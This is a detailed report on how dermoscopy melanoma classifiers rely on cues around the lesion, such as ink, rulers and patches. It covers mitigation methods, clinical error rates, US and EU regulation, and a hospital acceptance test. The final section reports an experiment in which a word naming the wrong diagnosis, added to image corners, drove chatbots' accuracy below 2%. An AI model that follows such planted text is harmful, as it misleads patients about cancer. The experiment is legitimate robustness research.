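A ruler, a patch or a dark corner in the image should not change the program's score, and neither should ink. Ink can be a sign that a doctor was worried, but if it raises the score, the doctor may mistake that score for an independent opinion.

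A tester can check how apparent size affects a classifier by cropping one photograph at several zoom levels. The lesion's true size is the same in every version, so the diagnosis should not change. If the tester instead supplies a different measurement in millimetres, some change in the score is reasonable.

The standard also helps judge the skin-tone swap, in which darkening the background raised one lesion's melanoma probability from 0.46 to 0.90, a rise of about 2.4 in the raw score. Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues list a light complexion among the risk factors for skin cancer, so darker skin should, if anything, have lowered the score. The model's response was therefore a fault, unless the edit also changed the lesion because the mask was poor.

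Covering all the surroundings at once tests this standard poorly because it removes ink and sun damage together. Some of the resulting change in the model's output may be justified and some not, and a single flip rate can't separate them. It also can't reveal when a model fails to use context that it should. A classifier that gave the same probability of actinic keratosis on sun-damaged and undamaged skin would pass a test that penalised every response to the surroundings, but it would not be using the sign that helped the medical students.

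## Which training methods reduce reliance on the surroundings?

Training on the lesion alone removes shortcuts in the surroundings, but it also removes sun damage and other useful context. Researchers have therefore tried to keep the surroundings in the image while making models depend on them less. Most of these methods reduce reliance on the cue they target. There is much less evidence that they help with other cues, and gains on images from new sources have been small or inconsistent.

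### Repainting the skin during training

Attia and Mukherjee's training method, CAMEO, rests on a simple idea: if the same lesion appears on several backgrounds with the same label, the background becomes less useful for predicting the label. The method has four steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier and make saliency maps for its training images.
2. Add faint noise to each image three times and measure how much its map changes.
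3. Turn the maps into rough lesion masks, keep the pixels inside them and paint synthetic skin outside.
4. Train a new network on the original images plus the repainted copies.

The copies include both melanomas and other lesions, so that repainted skin doesn't become a sign of one diagnosis. An image with a stable map gets one copy, in one of the three tones closest to the original skin. An image with an unstable map gets two copies, in tones from the whole range. Attia and Mukherjee reason that an unstable map is probably tracking something other than the lesion, so the network needs more varied backgrounds for that image. But an unstable map may also produce a bad mask, and then the rule makes extra copies of the lesions that repainting damages most. They didn't test whether leaving those images out would work better.

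Retraining cut the flip rate from 19.8% to 5.4%. Over five training runs, the average accuracy loss under a swap fell from 8.2 to 2.1 points. The retrained network did better on the swapped images in every run, by 1.8 to 13.2 points, and lost no accuracy on the original images.

Saliency maps may not be the best source of masks. On HAM10000, a simple brightness threshold, which separates dark pixels from light ones, overlapped dermatologists' outlines by 55%, compared with 43% for the saliency masks. Attia and Mukherjee argue that the threshold would do worse on dark skin, where lesions stand out less. That is plausible, but HAM10000's expert masks avoid both problems.

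### Realistic skin or just variety?

Attia and Mukherjee compared CAMEO with several alternatives on the same 342 test images. The figures come from single runs, except those for ordinary training, which are averages of five runs.

| Training method | Accuracy, original images | Accuracy, repainted skin |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.7% | 74.5% |
| CAMEO, realistic skin tones | 83.6% | 81.0% |
| Random colours instead of skin tones | 83.0% | 81.6% |
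| Backgrounds chosen to mislead a biased classifier | 83.0% | 79.8% |
| Flat colour (an earlier version of CAMEO) | 78.7% | 56.4% |

Random backgrounds worked as well as realistic skin, so Attia and Mukherjee don't claim that skin tones are necessary. The benefit seems to come from varying the background independently of the diagnosis.

They blame the flat version's failure on its unrealistic backgrounds, which they think gave the network a new shortcut. Lack of realism can't be the whole explanation, because the random backgrounds weren't realistic either. The flat version also differed from CAMEO in other ways. The final version was the first to repaint both classes equally, so a flat background may have become a sign of one diagnosis in the flat version.

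### Ignoring the surroundings or ignoring this edit?

Retraining made this kind of edit familiar, so the network may have learned to cope with it without learning to ignore surroundings in general.

The random-background network lost very little accuracy under the swap, although it had not trained on the skin tones in the test. This is some evidence that its robustness carries over to new colours. But the network trained on recoloured lesions also lost very little accuracy, and it had never trained on altered surroundings. A small loss on this test is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned to ignore the background.

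Real photographs are a harder test. Attia and Mukherjee collected 100 ISIC images of lesions on dark skin, half of them melanomas, and excluded any that were in HAM10000. They also identified the 63 images whose features inside the ordinary network were most similar to those of HAM10000 images. The table includes a second ordinary network, trained on all the available images instead of a balanced selection. The accuracy for the other 37 images is calculated from the published figures.

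| Training | All 100 | 63 similar images | Other 37 | AUC, 63 similar images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 1,548 images | 64% | 81.0% | 35% | 0.796 |
| CAMEO, same images plus repainted copies | 66% | 79.4% | 43% | 0.676 |
| Ordinary, all 6,998 images | 82% | 85.7% | 76% | 0.861 |

CAMEO got two more of the 100 images right than the ordinary network with the same starting images, but this difference could easily be luck. On the 63 similar images, it got one fewer right and had a much lower AUC. Attia and Mukherjee conclude that CAMEO was comparable to or better than the ordinary networks on this subset, but both had higher accuracy and AUC than CAMEO.

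The last row suggests that adding real photographs helped far more than repainting the skin. On the HAM10000 test images, the network trained on all the images had the lowest accuracy, at 74.3%. Its training set contained mostly benign lesions, so part of its success on dark skin could come from a threshold that happened to suit those images. But it also had the highest AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, on the 63 similar images. The sample is too small to settle the matter.

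### Trap sets and reversed gradients

A second approach leaves the images alone and tries to remove information about artifacts from the features that the network computes. Bissoto and colleagues tried this in 2020 with a method called gradient reversal. They attached seven small detectors to the middle of a network, one for each artifact they had labelled. After training the network on the diagnosis alone, they trained it and the detectors together, and updated the shared early layers using:

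∇*L*(diagnosis) − 0.3·Σₖ ∇*L*ₖ

*L*ₖ is the loss of detector *k*, and ∇ is the gradient, which shows how a loss changes with the weights. Each detector learns to find its artifact as usual, but the minus sign pushes the shared layers towards features that make the artifact harder to detect. If the detectors can no longer find a ruler in the features, the classifier should have trouble using one.

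Such a method is hard to judge because removing a shortcut usually lowers the score on ordinary test images. The researchers therefore used what they call trap sets, data splits that deliberately reverse the link between artifacts and diagnosis at test time. A model that relies less on artifacts should score higher on these splits.

The correlation with melanoma doesn't reverse for every artifact. In the strongest version of the 2022 trap sets, the correlation for rulers went from 0.35 in training to −0.34 in testing, but the correlation for coloured patches stayed negative, going from −0.06 to −0.32. A model that treated patches as a sign of a benign lesion would have done better on that test by using the shortcut.

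The table gives the AUCs for 2020. The Atlas includes an ordinary close-up photograph of most of its lesions as well as the dermoscopy image.

| Network and training | Trap test | Atlas, dermoscopy | Atlas, ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary | 0.447 | 0.722 | 0.658 |
| ResNet-18, reversed gradients | 0.514 | 0.760 | 0.682 |
| Inception-v4, ordinary | 0.526 | 0.785 | 0.634 |
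| ResNet-152, reversed gradients | 0.545 | 0.784 | 0.701 |

Gradient reversal helped ResNet-18 on all three tests, but the network's AUC on the trap test was still close to chance. Bissoto and colleagues emphasise the gain on ordinary photographs, which differ most from the training images. The largest gain, from 0.634 to 0.701, is between two different networks, so some of it may not be due to gradient reversal. For ResNet-18, the gain was 0.024, about the size of the variation between runs.

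Bissoto and colleagues think the method struggled because the network's features mix information about artifacts with information about the diagnosis. They also tried a larger training set with software-generated artifact labels, attached the detectors later in the network and gave the detectors more layers. None of this helped. Unlabelled cues could be another reason, since the method removes only the cues its detectors are trained to recognise.

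Attia and Mukherjee tried gradient reversal with a single target, the brightness of the image's border. Their network scored 73.4% on repainted skin, no better than a network trained the ordinary way. Border brightness is a crude summary of the surroundings, so the network could still have used their colour or texture.

### What a benchmark from other medical images adds

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) compares gradient reversal with other ways of separating a disease from a misleading cue. The methods were tested on handwritten digits, chest X-rays and retinal scans, but not on skin images, so the results can only suggest what to try in dermoscopy.

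In the X-ray experiment, the patient's sex matched the diagnosis of fluid around the lungs in 95% of the training images, and the researchers reversed this link for the hardest test. On that test, ordinary training gave an AUC of 0.46, gradient reversal gave 0.64, and repeating the rare combinations of sex and diagnosis during training gave 0.84.

Adding a second method to this rebalancing sometimes helped. The researchers split the network's features into one group for the disease and one for the misleading cue, then penalised any statistical dependence between the groups. Combined with rebalancing, this gave an AUC of 0.85 on the X-rays, hardly better than rebalancing alone. On the retinal scans, where the cue was artificial image noise, it raised the AUC from 0.90 to 0.98.

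Rebalancing is simple enough that any dermoscopy study of a more complicated method should include it as a comparison. But it needs at least a few examples of each combination of diagnosis and artifact, and Nauta and colleagues found no patches beside cancers in their ISIC images, so there were none to repeat. The benchmark also used one known cue at a time, while a dermoscopy image may contain several known artifacts and others that nobody has labelled.

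### Penalties for using a patch

*Interpretations are useful* adds a term to the training loss for any influence that a coloured patch has on the output:

*L* = *L*(diagnosis) + λ·|*β*(patch)|

To calculate *β*, the program splits each layer's output into a part from the patch and a part from everything else. It carries both parts through to the final score, where *β* is the patch's share. A larger λ makes training push that share more strongly toward zero.

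The method requires the locations of the patches. *Interpretations are useful* describes software that divides each image into regions of similar colour and selects those that differ strongly from typical light skin. This avoids drawing masks by hand, but on an image of dark skin, the software could wrongly select the skin itself as a patch.

The table shows the average results of three training runs on ISIC images. F1 combines sensitivity and precision in one number, 2·(sensitivity × precision)/(sensitivity + precision).

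| Training | AUC, images without patches | F1, images without patches | AUC, all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| Leaving out training images with patches | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Penalty on the patch's share | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| Older penalty based on gradients | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.86 |

The penalty gave the best results, but leaving out images with patches is much simpler and gave an AUC only 0.01 lower. The older penalty did considerably worse than ordinary training, perhaps partly because it needed so much memory that the researchers had to use smaller batches and a low learning rate.

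These tests didn't include cancers with a patch beside them, where the shortcut is most dangerous. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) tested such cases. They added artificial patches to every benign training image and to no malignant ones, then trained networks with and without a penalty.

| Training | Benign, no patch | Malignant, no patch | Malignant, patch added |
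|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 4% | 99% | 0% |
| Penalty on the benign score | 66% | 88% | 17% |
| Penalty on both scores | 74% | 88% | 43% |

With the usual penalty, the network's reliance on patches seemed largely corrected when it was tested on images without them. But when the researchers added patches to the images of cancers, it detected only 17% of the cancers.

This happens because these networks calculate separate scores for "benign" and "malignant", and the usual penalty covers only the score for the correct label. A patch on a benign image can no longer raise the benign score, but it can still lower the malignant one, which means the network has learned to treat the absence of a patch as a sign of cancer. If an image of a cancer has a malignant score of 1 and a benign score of 0, the network gives a 73% probability of cancer. If a patch lowers the malignant score to −3, the probability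 drops to 5%, although the benign score hasn't changed.

Hesse and colleagues therefore penalised the patch's influence on both scores, which roughly doubled the computation needed for training. Adding a patch still cut accuracy on cancers from 88% to 43%, so their conclusion that the penalty removed the bias is too strong. They based it on average accuracy on images without patches, which was 81% and matched that of a network trained without any artificial patches.

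Leaving out images with patches has a similar weakness. *S²COPE* describes a system that finds visual concepts such as "orange circular marker" without being given their names, and uses them to filter the training set. The filter caught 83.4% of the images with artifacts. Adding a patch caused errors on 74.9% of the cancers that the classifier had got right before filtering, and still did so on 59.9% after filtering and retraining. Some patches remained in the training set, and those in the test may have been unfamiliar to the classifier, as Nauta and colleagues suspected for their own retrained classifier.

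### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training lowers the average loss, so a small group of images that contradicts a shortcut has little effect. Suppose 95 melanomas with rulers have an average loss of 0.1 and five moles with rulers have an average loss of 2.0. The overall average is only 0.195, even though the model gets the moles badly wrong.

In 2022, Bissoto and colleagues used GroupDRO, which instead tries to lower the loss on the group where it is highest. In the example, it would concentrate on the five moles. The researchers made a group for each combination of artifacts and diagnosis. Seven artifacts and two diagnoses allow 2⁷ × 2 = 256 groups, of which just over 90 contained training images. For ISIC 2019, the artifact labels came from software trained on the researchers' hand-labelled images.

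On the strongest trap set, GroupDRO raised the AUC from 0.58 to 0.68. Adding NoiseCrop, which gives the image a noisy background and enlarges the lesion at test time, raised it to 0.74. NoiseCrop alone brought the ordinary network above 0.72, so most of the improvement did not require retraining. When the artifacts were less misleading, GroupDRO lowered the AUC, as expected if the ordinary network had been benefiting from them.

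The choice of training settings also affects performance. When the researchers used the trap test itself to choose the settings, the AUC reached 0.77. A hospital couldn't do this, because it wouldn't know in advance how the artifacts in future images would differ.

Results on the external datasets were much less consistent. GroupDRO without NoiseCrop helped on PH2, and on the Atlas's ordinary photographs when the training set was strongly biased. It did not help on the Atlas's dermoscopy images. GroupDRO with NoiseCrop helped consistently only on PAD-UFES-20, a collection of smartphone photographs.

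Bissoto and colleagues point out that the gains depended on which artifacts the new images contained. PH2 has dark corners and PAD-UFES-20 has ink, both similar to those in ISIC, while the Atlas has rulers of a different style and few dark corners. The researchers conclude that the networks had learned to avoid the artifacts in their training groups, not to rely on medical features. This explanation fits the results, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and the four collections also differ in cameras, patients and lesions.

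### Editing a trained network

Retraining a network takes time and needs the original data. In *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) instead change the weights of a trained network directly. They start with pairs of images, one with a coloured patch and one in which a person has covered the patch with skin from elsewhere in the picture. They aim to make the network process the first image as it does the second.

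A layer multiplies its input *k* by a grid of weights *W*. Let *k* be the input that comes from the patch and *v* the output that the cleaned image produces. For a purely linear layer, the edit is:

*W*′ = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*)·(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ / (*k*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*)

Multiplying *W*′ by *k* gives exactly *v*, so the layer's output for the patch is now the same as for clean skin. *C* summarises the inputs that the layer usually receives, and including it limits how much the edit changes the layer's output for those inputs. The program estimates which layer contributes most to the difference between the two images, edits that layer and checks again. It stops when the difference is small enough or overall accuracy has fallen too far.

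On ISIC, the unedited network correctly classified 87.5% of benign lesions with patches and 61.5% of those without, a gap of 26 points. After an edit based on ten cleaned images, the figures were 62.5% and 61.0%, a gap of 1.5 points. Further training on the same number of cleaned images left a gap of 21 points, and always editing the last layer left a gap of 4.5 points. Overall accuracy rose from 79.0% to 80.0%.

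The edit removed the advantage that patches gave, but the network got no better at recognising benign lesions and still misclassified about four in ten of them. Yang and colleagues also tested for the gap only on benign lesions. This isn't enough, because Hesse and colleagues' results show that a network can stop using patches as evidence of a benign lesion and still miss most cancers that have a patch.

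### Requirements and tests on other cues

The methods differ in what they require and in whether researchers have tested them on images with cues they didn't target.

| Method | What it requires | Retraining | Result beyond the targeted cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background replacement | A lesion mask for each training image | Yes | Almost no change in accuracy on 100 dark-skin images |
| Gradient reversal | Artifact labels | Yes | Small gains on the Atlas with ResNet-18 |
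| Explanation penalty | The location of each patch | Yes | Not tested on other artifacts |
| GroupDRO | Artifact labels | Yes | Gains on some external collections |
| NoiseCrop | A lesion mask for each test image | No | Consistent gain on one of four external collections |
| Model editing | About ten hand-cleaned images | No | Not tested on other artifacts in ISIC |

The external tests don't isolate untargeted cues, because the new collections share some artifacts with ISIC. A cleaner experiment would leave one artifact out of the training method and test that artifact alone. For example, a researcher could train a network using GroupDRO with labels for every artifact except rulers, then add rulers to the test images. If its predictions changed as much as an ordinary network's, the method would have taught it to ignore only the labeled artifacts.

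Two years after the GroupDRO experiments, Bissoto said in a workshop talk, *Guiding Models to Mitigate Bias in Skin Lesion Analysis* (2024), that robustness to artifacts "did not lead to more robust representation in general". He suggested also giving networks information about what they should use, such as lesion masks and maps of the structures that dermatologists look for. Earlier evidence is discouraging, since adding maps of these structures to whole images in 2019 didn't raise the AUC, although the maps may have been poor.

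For a single known artifact, the low-effort methods are hard to improve on. Leaving out the affected images worked nearly as well as the explanation penalty, and editing needed only ten cleaned images. Whichever method developers choose, they should then test the model by adding the artifact to images of cancers, because several of these repairs seemed successful until they were tested this way.

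## What does this reliance mean for clinical use?

Hospitals can't retrain the commercial classifiers they buy, so if developers don't remove a classifier's reliance on the lesion's surroundings, it can affect patients' diagnoses. A misleading cue can lead to an unnecessary operation on a mole or a missed melanoma, depending on what the software learned from its training images. US rules set accuracy standards for such software but don't specifically require a test of how the surroundings affect its results. A hospital will probably have to test for itself how its software responds to the pen marks and rulers in its own images.

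### Errors in a clinic with 1,000 lesions

Suppose a clinic photographs 1,000 lesions, 20 of which are melanomas, and its software has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 85%. The second column of the table shows what happens if a cue such as ink lowers the specificity to 70%. The third shows what happens if half of the melanomas have a cue that the software associates with benign lesions, and it detects only 50% of that half.

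| | No misleading cue | Cue raises false alarms | Cue hides melanomas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanomas flagged | 18 | 18 | 14 |
| Melanomas missed | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Benign lesions flagged | 147 | 294 | 147 |
| Share of warnings that are melanomas | 10.9% | 5.8% | 8.7% |

The fall in specificity adds 147 false alarms. A clinic could expect a fall of this size if it used a network similar to the one in Winkler and colleagues' ink experiment and marked about two in five of its benign lesions. That network lost 38 points of specificity when moles had ink beside them.

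A false alarm doesn't always lead to surgery, because a dermatologist can overrule the software. But doctors already perform dozens of unnecessary biopsies for every melanoma they find, as Marchetti, Cowen and colleagues (2023) note in *Prospective validation of dermoscopy-based open-source artificial intelligence for melanoma diagnosis*. If the clinic's doctors removed a third of the 147 extra lesions, 49 more patients would have unnecessary surgery.

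The third column has fewer additional errors, but they are more dangerous. A doctor examines the lesion again after a false alarm, and a pathologist examines the tissue if the doctor removes it, but a patient who is wrongly reassured may go home with an untreated melanoma. Coloured patches caused this second kind of error in Nauta and colleagues' network, so a similar network could miss many melanomas at a clinic that puts a patch beside every lesion.

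### New clinics, cameras and patients

Even without an obvious cue such as ink, software may perform differently at a new clinic. Bolelli and colleagues' networks did much worse on images from Modena than on ISIC images. Attia and Mukherjee's ordinary network classified only 64 of 100 images of dark skin correctly.

Studies of new patients give a better idea of performance in practice than tests on stored image collections. *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics* (Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues, 2026) combined 11 such studies. On average, AI had a sensitivity of 80.9% and a specificity of 75.6%, compared with 78.6% and 75.3% for dermatologists. Only one study provided usable figures for dermatologists working with AI, who reached a sensitivity of 91.9% and a specificity of 83.7%.

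A hospital shouldn't expect to match these averages, because AI sensitivity ranged from 16.4% to 100% across results. The ten AI results also come from only five studies, and each counts equally in the average, whether it is based on 18 melanomas or 140. Nine of the 11 studies preselected patients with suspicious or pigmented lesions, which left out many of the benign lesions that doctors normally see.

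Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues list image quality, different devices and patient selection as possible reasons for AI to perform differently in practice. They don't compare images with and without ink or rulers, so their results can't show how much the lesion's surroundings contribute to any difference.

### Ink in the ISIC 2019 challenge

The 2019 ISIC challenge provides that comparison for ink. The organisers analysed the entries in *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis* (Combalia, Codella and colleagues, 2022). Teams trained their programs on images from Vienna and Barcelona, and the test images included diagnoses missing from the training data. Medical students labelled features such as pen marks.

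*Test-Time Selection for Robust Skin Lesion Analysis*, a 2023 workshop talk by Bissoto, Barata and colleagues, cites this analysis for a melanoma recall (sensitivity) of 0.53 on images with pen marks, compared with 0.7 overall. Both figures match the original paper, where they are averages for the 25 best programs. Recall for unmarked melanomas was 0.71, which is a fairer comparison than the overall figure. The table shows how the programs classified the melanomas.

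| Program's answer | Melanomas without pen marks | Melanomas with pen marks |
|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 71% | 53% |
| Mole | 13% | 23% |
| Basal cell carcinoma (a common skin cancer) | 3% | 10% |
| Actinic keratosis | 4% | 4% |
| Anything else | 9% | 11% |

The talk suggests that marked melanomas are hard to classify because pen marks appeared with actinic keratosis and basal cell carcinoma in the training images. This could explain why more of them were called basal cell carcinoma. But the share called actinic keratosis didn't rise, and the largest increase was in melanomas called moles, so the explanation is incomplete at best.

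Winkler and colleagues found that ink raised melanoma scores, but here the programs recognised a smaller share of marked melanomas than of unmarked ones. The two results may not conflict, because the marked and unmarked melanomas in the challenge were different lesions, and doctors may have marked those that were harder to recognise. The programs also did worse on marked moles, calling 9.8% of them melanoma, compared with 7.6% of unmarked ones. A hospital therefore can't assume that ink will only raise its software's melanoma scores.

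### One camera and no melanomas found

The results for the MoleMax camera are more worrying. The 25 best programs correctly classified 99.0% of the moles photographed with it, but they also classified every MoleMax melanoma as a mole. Very few of the MoleMax images in the training data show melanomas, so a program that detected the camera could score well by classifying every image from it as a mole.

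Combalia and colleagues attribute the difference to the uneven numbers of moles and melanomas from each source. The MoleMax test set may have contained very few melanomas, and melanomas found during monitoring may look unusually harmless. But doctors monitor moles to find the few that are melanomas, so a program that misses those would be of little use.

Patients also have conditions that the software was not trained to recognize. The 25 best programs classified 47.1% of the images from untrained categories as malignant. Most of these images showed benign conditions such as scars and inflammation. A test that includes only moles and melanomas would not reveal these false alarms.

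The best program's balanced accuracy was 82.0% on images from Vienna and 58.8% on those from Barcelona, which the organisers had chosen to better reflect clinical practice. Accuracy on a well-controlled collection can therefore be a poor guide to accuracy on harder images. The gap doesn't show how programs would perform at an unfamiliar hospital, because both cities also supplied training images.

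### Products already in use

The best-known devices authorised in the US use measurements other than ordinary dermoscopy photographs. European products analyse these photographs, and one British product can discharge patients without a dermatologist. The table lists some examples.

| Product | What it analyses | Status |
|---|---|---|
| MelaFind | Images taken at several wavelengths of light | US approval in 2011, for dermatologists |
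| Nevisense | Electrical resistance of the skin | US approval in 2017, for dermatologists |
| DermaSensor | Light reflected from the lesion | US authorisation for primary care, patients aged 40 and over |
| Moleanalyzer-pro | Dermoscopy photographs | Approved for sale in Europe |
| DERM | Dermoscopy photographs | In use at 18 NHS trusts in South East England |
| DERM Zero | Photographs from a standard smartphone | Certified, according to its maker in June 2026 |

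Fierce Biotech's *FDA clears handheld, AI-powered optical probe to evaluate lesions for skin cancer* describes DermaSensor as an aid for deciding whether to refer a patient to a dermatologist. SciBase, which makes Nevisense, applied in July for a new US clearance to expand its market (SciBase, 2026).

Stanciuc (2026), in *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone*, reports that DERM can discharge patients whose lesions it judges harmless. If a cue outside the lesion lowered a melanoma's score, the patient could go home without seeing a dermatologist. Skin Analytics (2026), which makes DERM and DERM Zero, says the latter uses Class III medical device technology, the highest risk class in European and British device law. A standard smartphone photograph can include more of the lesion's surroundings than a dermoscopy image, so it is more important to test how those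 surroundings affect the result.

### What US and European rules require

In March 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) moved some skin-lesion software from its strictest class to the middle one. Its order, *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices* (2026), covers devices for physicians trained in diagnosing skin cancer. The FDA put it into effect on 24 April. Manufacturers can now apply by showing that a new device is substantially equivalent to an authorised one and meets a list of requirements:

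- Doctors must be more accurate with the device than without it.
- The device alone must detect at least 90% of lesions that are likely to spread, such as melanomas, unless the manufacturer can justify a lower figure.
- Tests must cover different ages, body sites and skin types.
- The software must work with the specified cameras and give consistent results across operators and "challenging use conditions".

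Doctors may use these devices to aid a diagnosis, but not as its sole basis. The manufacturer must also monitor performance after sale, unless the FDA decides that the earlier evidence is enough. Most members of the FDA's advisory panel thought there wasn't enough information to set adequate requirements, but the agency disagreed.

The order doesn't mention a test that changes only the lesion's surroundings. Such a test could count as a challenging use condition, but the wording lets a manufacturer choose others. A device could also meet the 90% requirement while relying on a serious shortcut. If 5% of melanomas had a coloured patch beside them, a device that detected 19% of those and 94% of the rest would have an overall sensitivity of 90.3%.

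In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation already applies to diagnostic software. The AI Act will add duties for high-risk systems, including data bias checks and robustness requirements. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The later date applies to AI in products that already need an outside assessment under EU safety law, including most diagnostic medical software. The Act doesn't specify a test for how a lesion's surroundings affect a classifier.

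No manufacturer or regulator appears to have published such a test for an authorised product. The public evidence comes mainly from researchers such as Winkler, Sies and their colleagues, who tested commercial networks on images with ink marks, rulers and dark corners.

### An acceptance test for a hospital

A hospital can test software before using it on patients, much as it would check a new laboratory instrument. The test needs images from its own clinic, because ink, rulers and cameras differ between hospitals. It could work as follows:

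1. Collect several hundred consecutive lesions, photographed by the usual staff with the usual equipment. Include scars, inflamed skin and the full range of local skin tones, and add stored images of confirmed melanomas.
2. Have a dermatologist draw the lesion masks and a second dermatologist redraw some of them, to check how much they differ.
3. Set limits for additional false alarms and missed melanomas before running the software.
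4. Blur, brighten, cover and replace the surroundings separately, at several strengths. Make matching changes to equal areas of plain skin and lesion as controls.
5. Photograph new lesions before and after adding the hospital's own ink, ruler or sticker.
6. Repeat the test when the camera, lens or software changes.

Some products accept images only from their own camera, which rules out the digital changes in step 4. The paired photographs, the most realistic part of the test, would still work. They should include melanomas as well as moles, because a cue can affect the two differently.

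The limits should reflect what the clinic can handle. If it can manage 30 more false alarms per 1,000 lesions, and 980 of those lesions are benign, specificity should fall by no more than about 3.1 percentage points. Suppose the clinic photographs 300 moles that the software correctly clears, then adds ink and photographs them again. If three now get a warning, the observed rate is 1% and the true rate is unlikely to be above 2.6%, so the software passes. If six do, the observed rate is 2%, but the true rate could be as high as 3.9%, so the clinic can't be confident that the software meets the limit.

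The rate of missed melanomas is harder to measure because melanomas are rare. If the software flags 60 melanomas both before and after their surroundings are changed, it could still miss up to about 5% of such melanomas in the long run. A clinic that finds 20 melanomas in every 1,000 lesions would need about 3,000 lesions to collect 60. Hospitals with the same software and cameras could pool their melanoma images, but each would still need to test how its own marks and rulers affect the software.

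Petrie, Larson and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying acceptable artefact ranges for dermatologic classification algorithms*, set limits differently. They applied increasingly strong blur, colour shifts and brightness changes to whole images, and measured specificity while holding sensitivity fixed. They considered a change too strong when it reduced the software's performance by more than the difference between an expert and an average dermatologist. For one network, a moderate blur exceeded this limit, lowering specificity from 85% to 74%.

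A hospital could apply the same method to the lesion's surroundings alone. Petrie and colleagues cropped out coloured patches where they could, after early experiments showed that their networks used the patches as cues. A hospital should leave such objects in its images, because it is testing whether they matter.

A new camera can change the colours of every image, and a software update can change what the model uses. In one study reviewed by Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues, the developer updated DERM partway through, so the researchers had to report results for two versions. The FDA says that changes to a model's training data or warning threshold would probably need a new clearance, unless the manufacturer follows a plan the agency has already approved. Clearance doesn't show how the new version responds to a particular hospital's ink, so the hospital still needs to repeat its own test.

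A classifier that passes the test may still have other problems. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, a review from October 2026, recommends that developers test software on images from outside sources and on new patients before calling it ready for clinics, then monitor it for gradual changes, new devices and uncommon inputs. It also recommends reporting how often the software fails to give an answer. Without that figure, software could appear more accurate by rejecting every difficult image.

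### Should doctors photograph lesions before marking them?

The simplest way to avoid errors caused by ink is to photograph the lesion first and mark it afterwards. This takes almost no extra effort and works with any software. In the example clinic, if ink lowered specificity by 38 points, marking 40% of the benign lesions would add about 150 false alarms, while marking 10% would add about 37.

But instructions can't prevent every problem. Busy staff may forget them, and another doctor may have already marked the lesion. Some equipment adds a ruler automatically, and the lens can cause dark corners. Patients also have hair, tattoos and scars that staff can't remove for a photograph.

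Software could instead reject images that it can't classify reliably, as Petrie and colleagues recommend. This is safer than giving a wrong answer, but only if staff can take a better photograph or send the patient to a dermatologist. If the software rejected every image with ink, a clinic that marks 40% of its lesions would need another way to assess that 40%. The software must also detect the problem, and the detectors that Bissoto and colleagues trained on ISIC often failed to find ink and rulers in the Atlas.

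Manufacturers should therefore have to show that their software works in ordinary practice. The FDA's order supports this by requiring tests under the conditions in which doctors are expected to use the device. If doctors commonly mark lesions before photographing them, the tests should include marked lesions. Photographing lesions before marking them is still a worthwhile extra precaution, especially while a hospital waits for a better version of the software.

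### General chatbots

A hospital's precautions don't protect people who upload photographs to a general chatbot. *AI in Dermato-Oncology* (2026) tested three such chatbots in April 2026 on 52 dermoscopy images from ISIC, half of melanomas and half of moles. Each chatbot was asked about every image three times through its public website, and the table shows the results for its majority answers.

| Model | Sensitivity | Specificity |
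|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 61.5% | 65.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.5% | 76.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.4% | 100% |

When each answer was counted separately, accuracy was between 58.3% and 62.2%, not much better than guessing. Gemini classified every mole as benign but missed 22 of the 26 melanomas, so a benign result from it offered very little reassurance.

The experimenters also added a small word contradicting the true diagnosis to the corner of each image. The lesion stayed the same, but accuracy fell to 1.9% or less for all three models. Repeating the question didn't help, because the models nearly always gave the same wrong answer. Their stated confidence didn't fall much, and for one model it rose.

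This was a worst case, because the experimenters knew the diagnosis and always added the wrong one to the image. They didn't test an unrelated word, so the result doesn't show whether any text would disrupt the models or only text that names a diagnosis. But misleading text can get into an image by accident. For example, a screenshot from a teaching file may include a diagnosis, and software that exports medical records may add labels.

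Accuracy on unaltered images may have been low partly because many of the moles were atypical and so harder to classify. The sample was also small and included no one with the two darkest skin types. Newer models may do better, and a more detailed prompt might have helped the models tested.

Apps made specifically for skin cancer aren't necessarily safer. As of its March 2026 order, the FDA had not authorised any app for the public to use in assessing skin lesions. In December, ABC News' *Doctors warn about skin cancer detection app use* (2026) reported on a study that found such apps may be unreliable.
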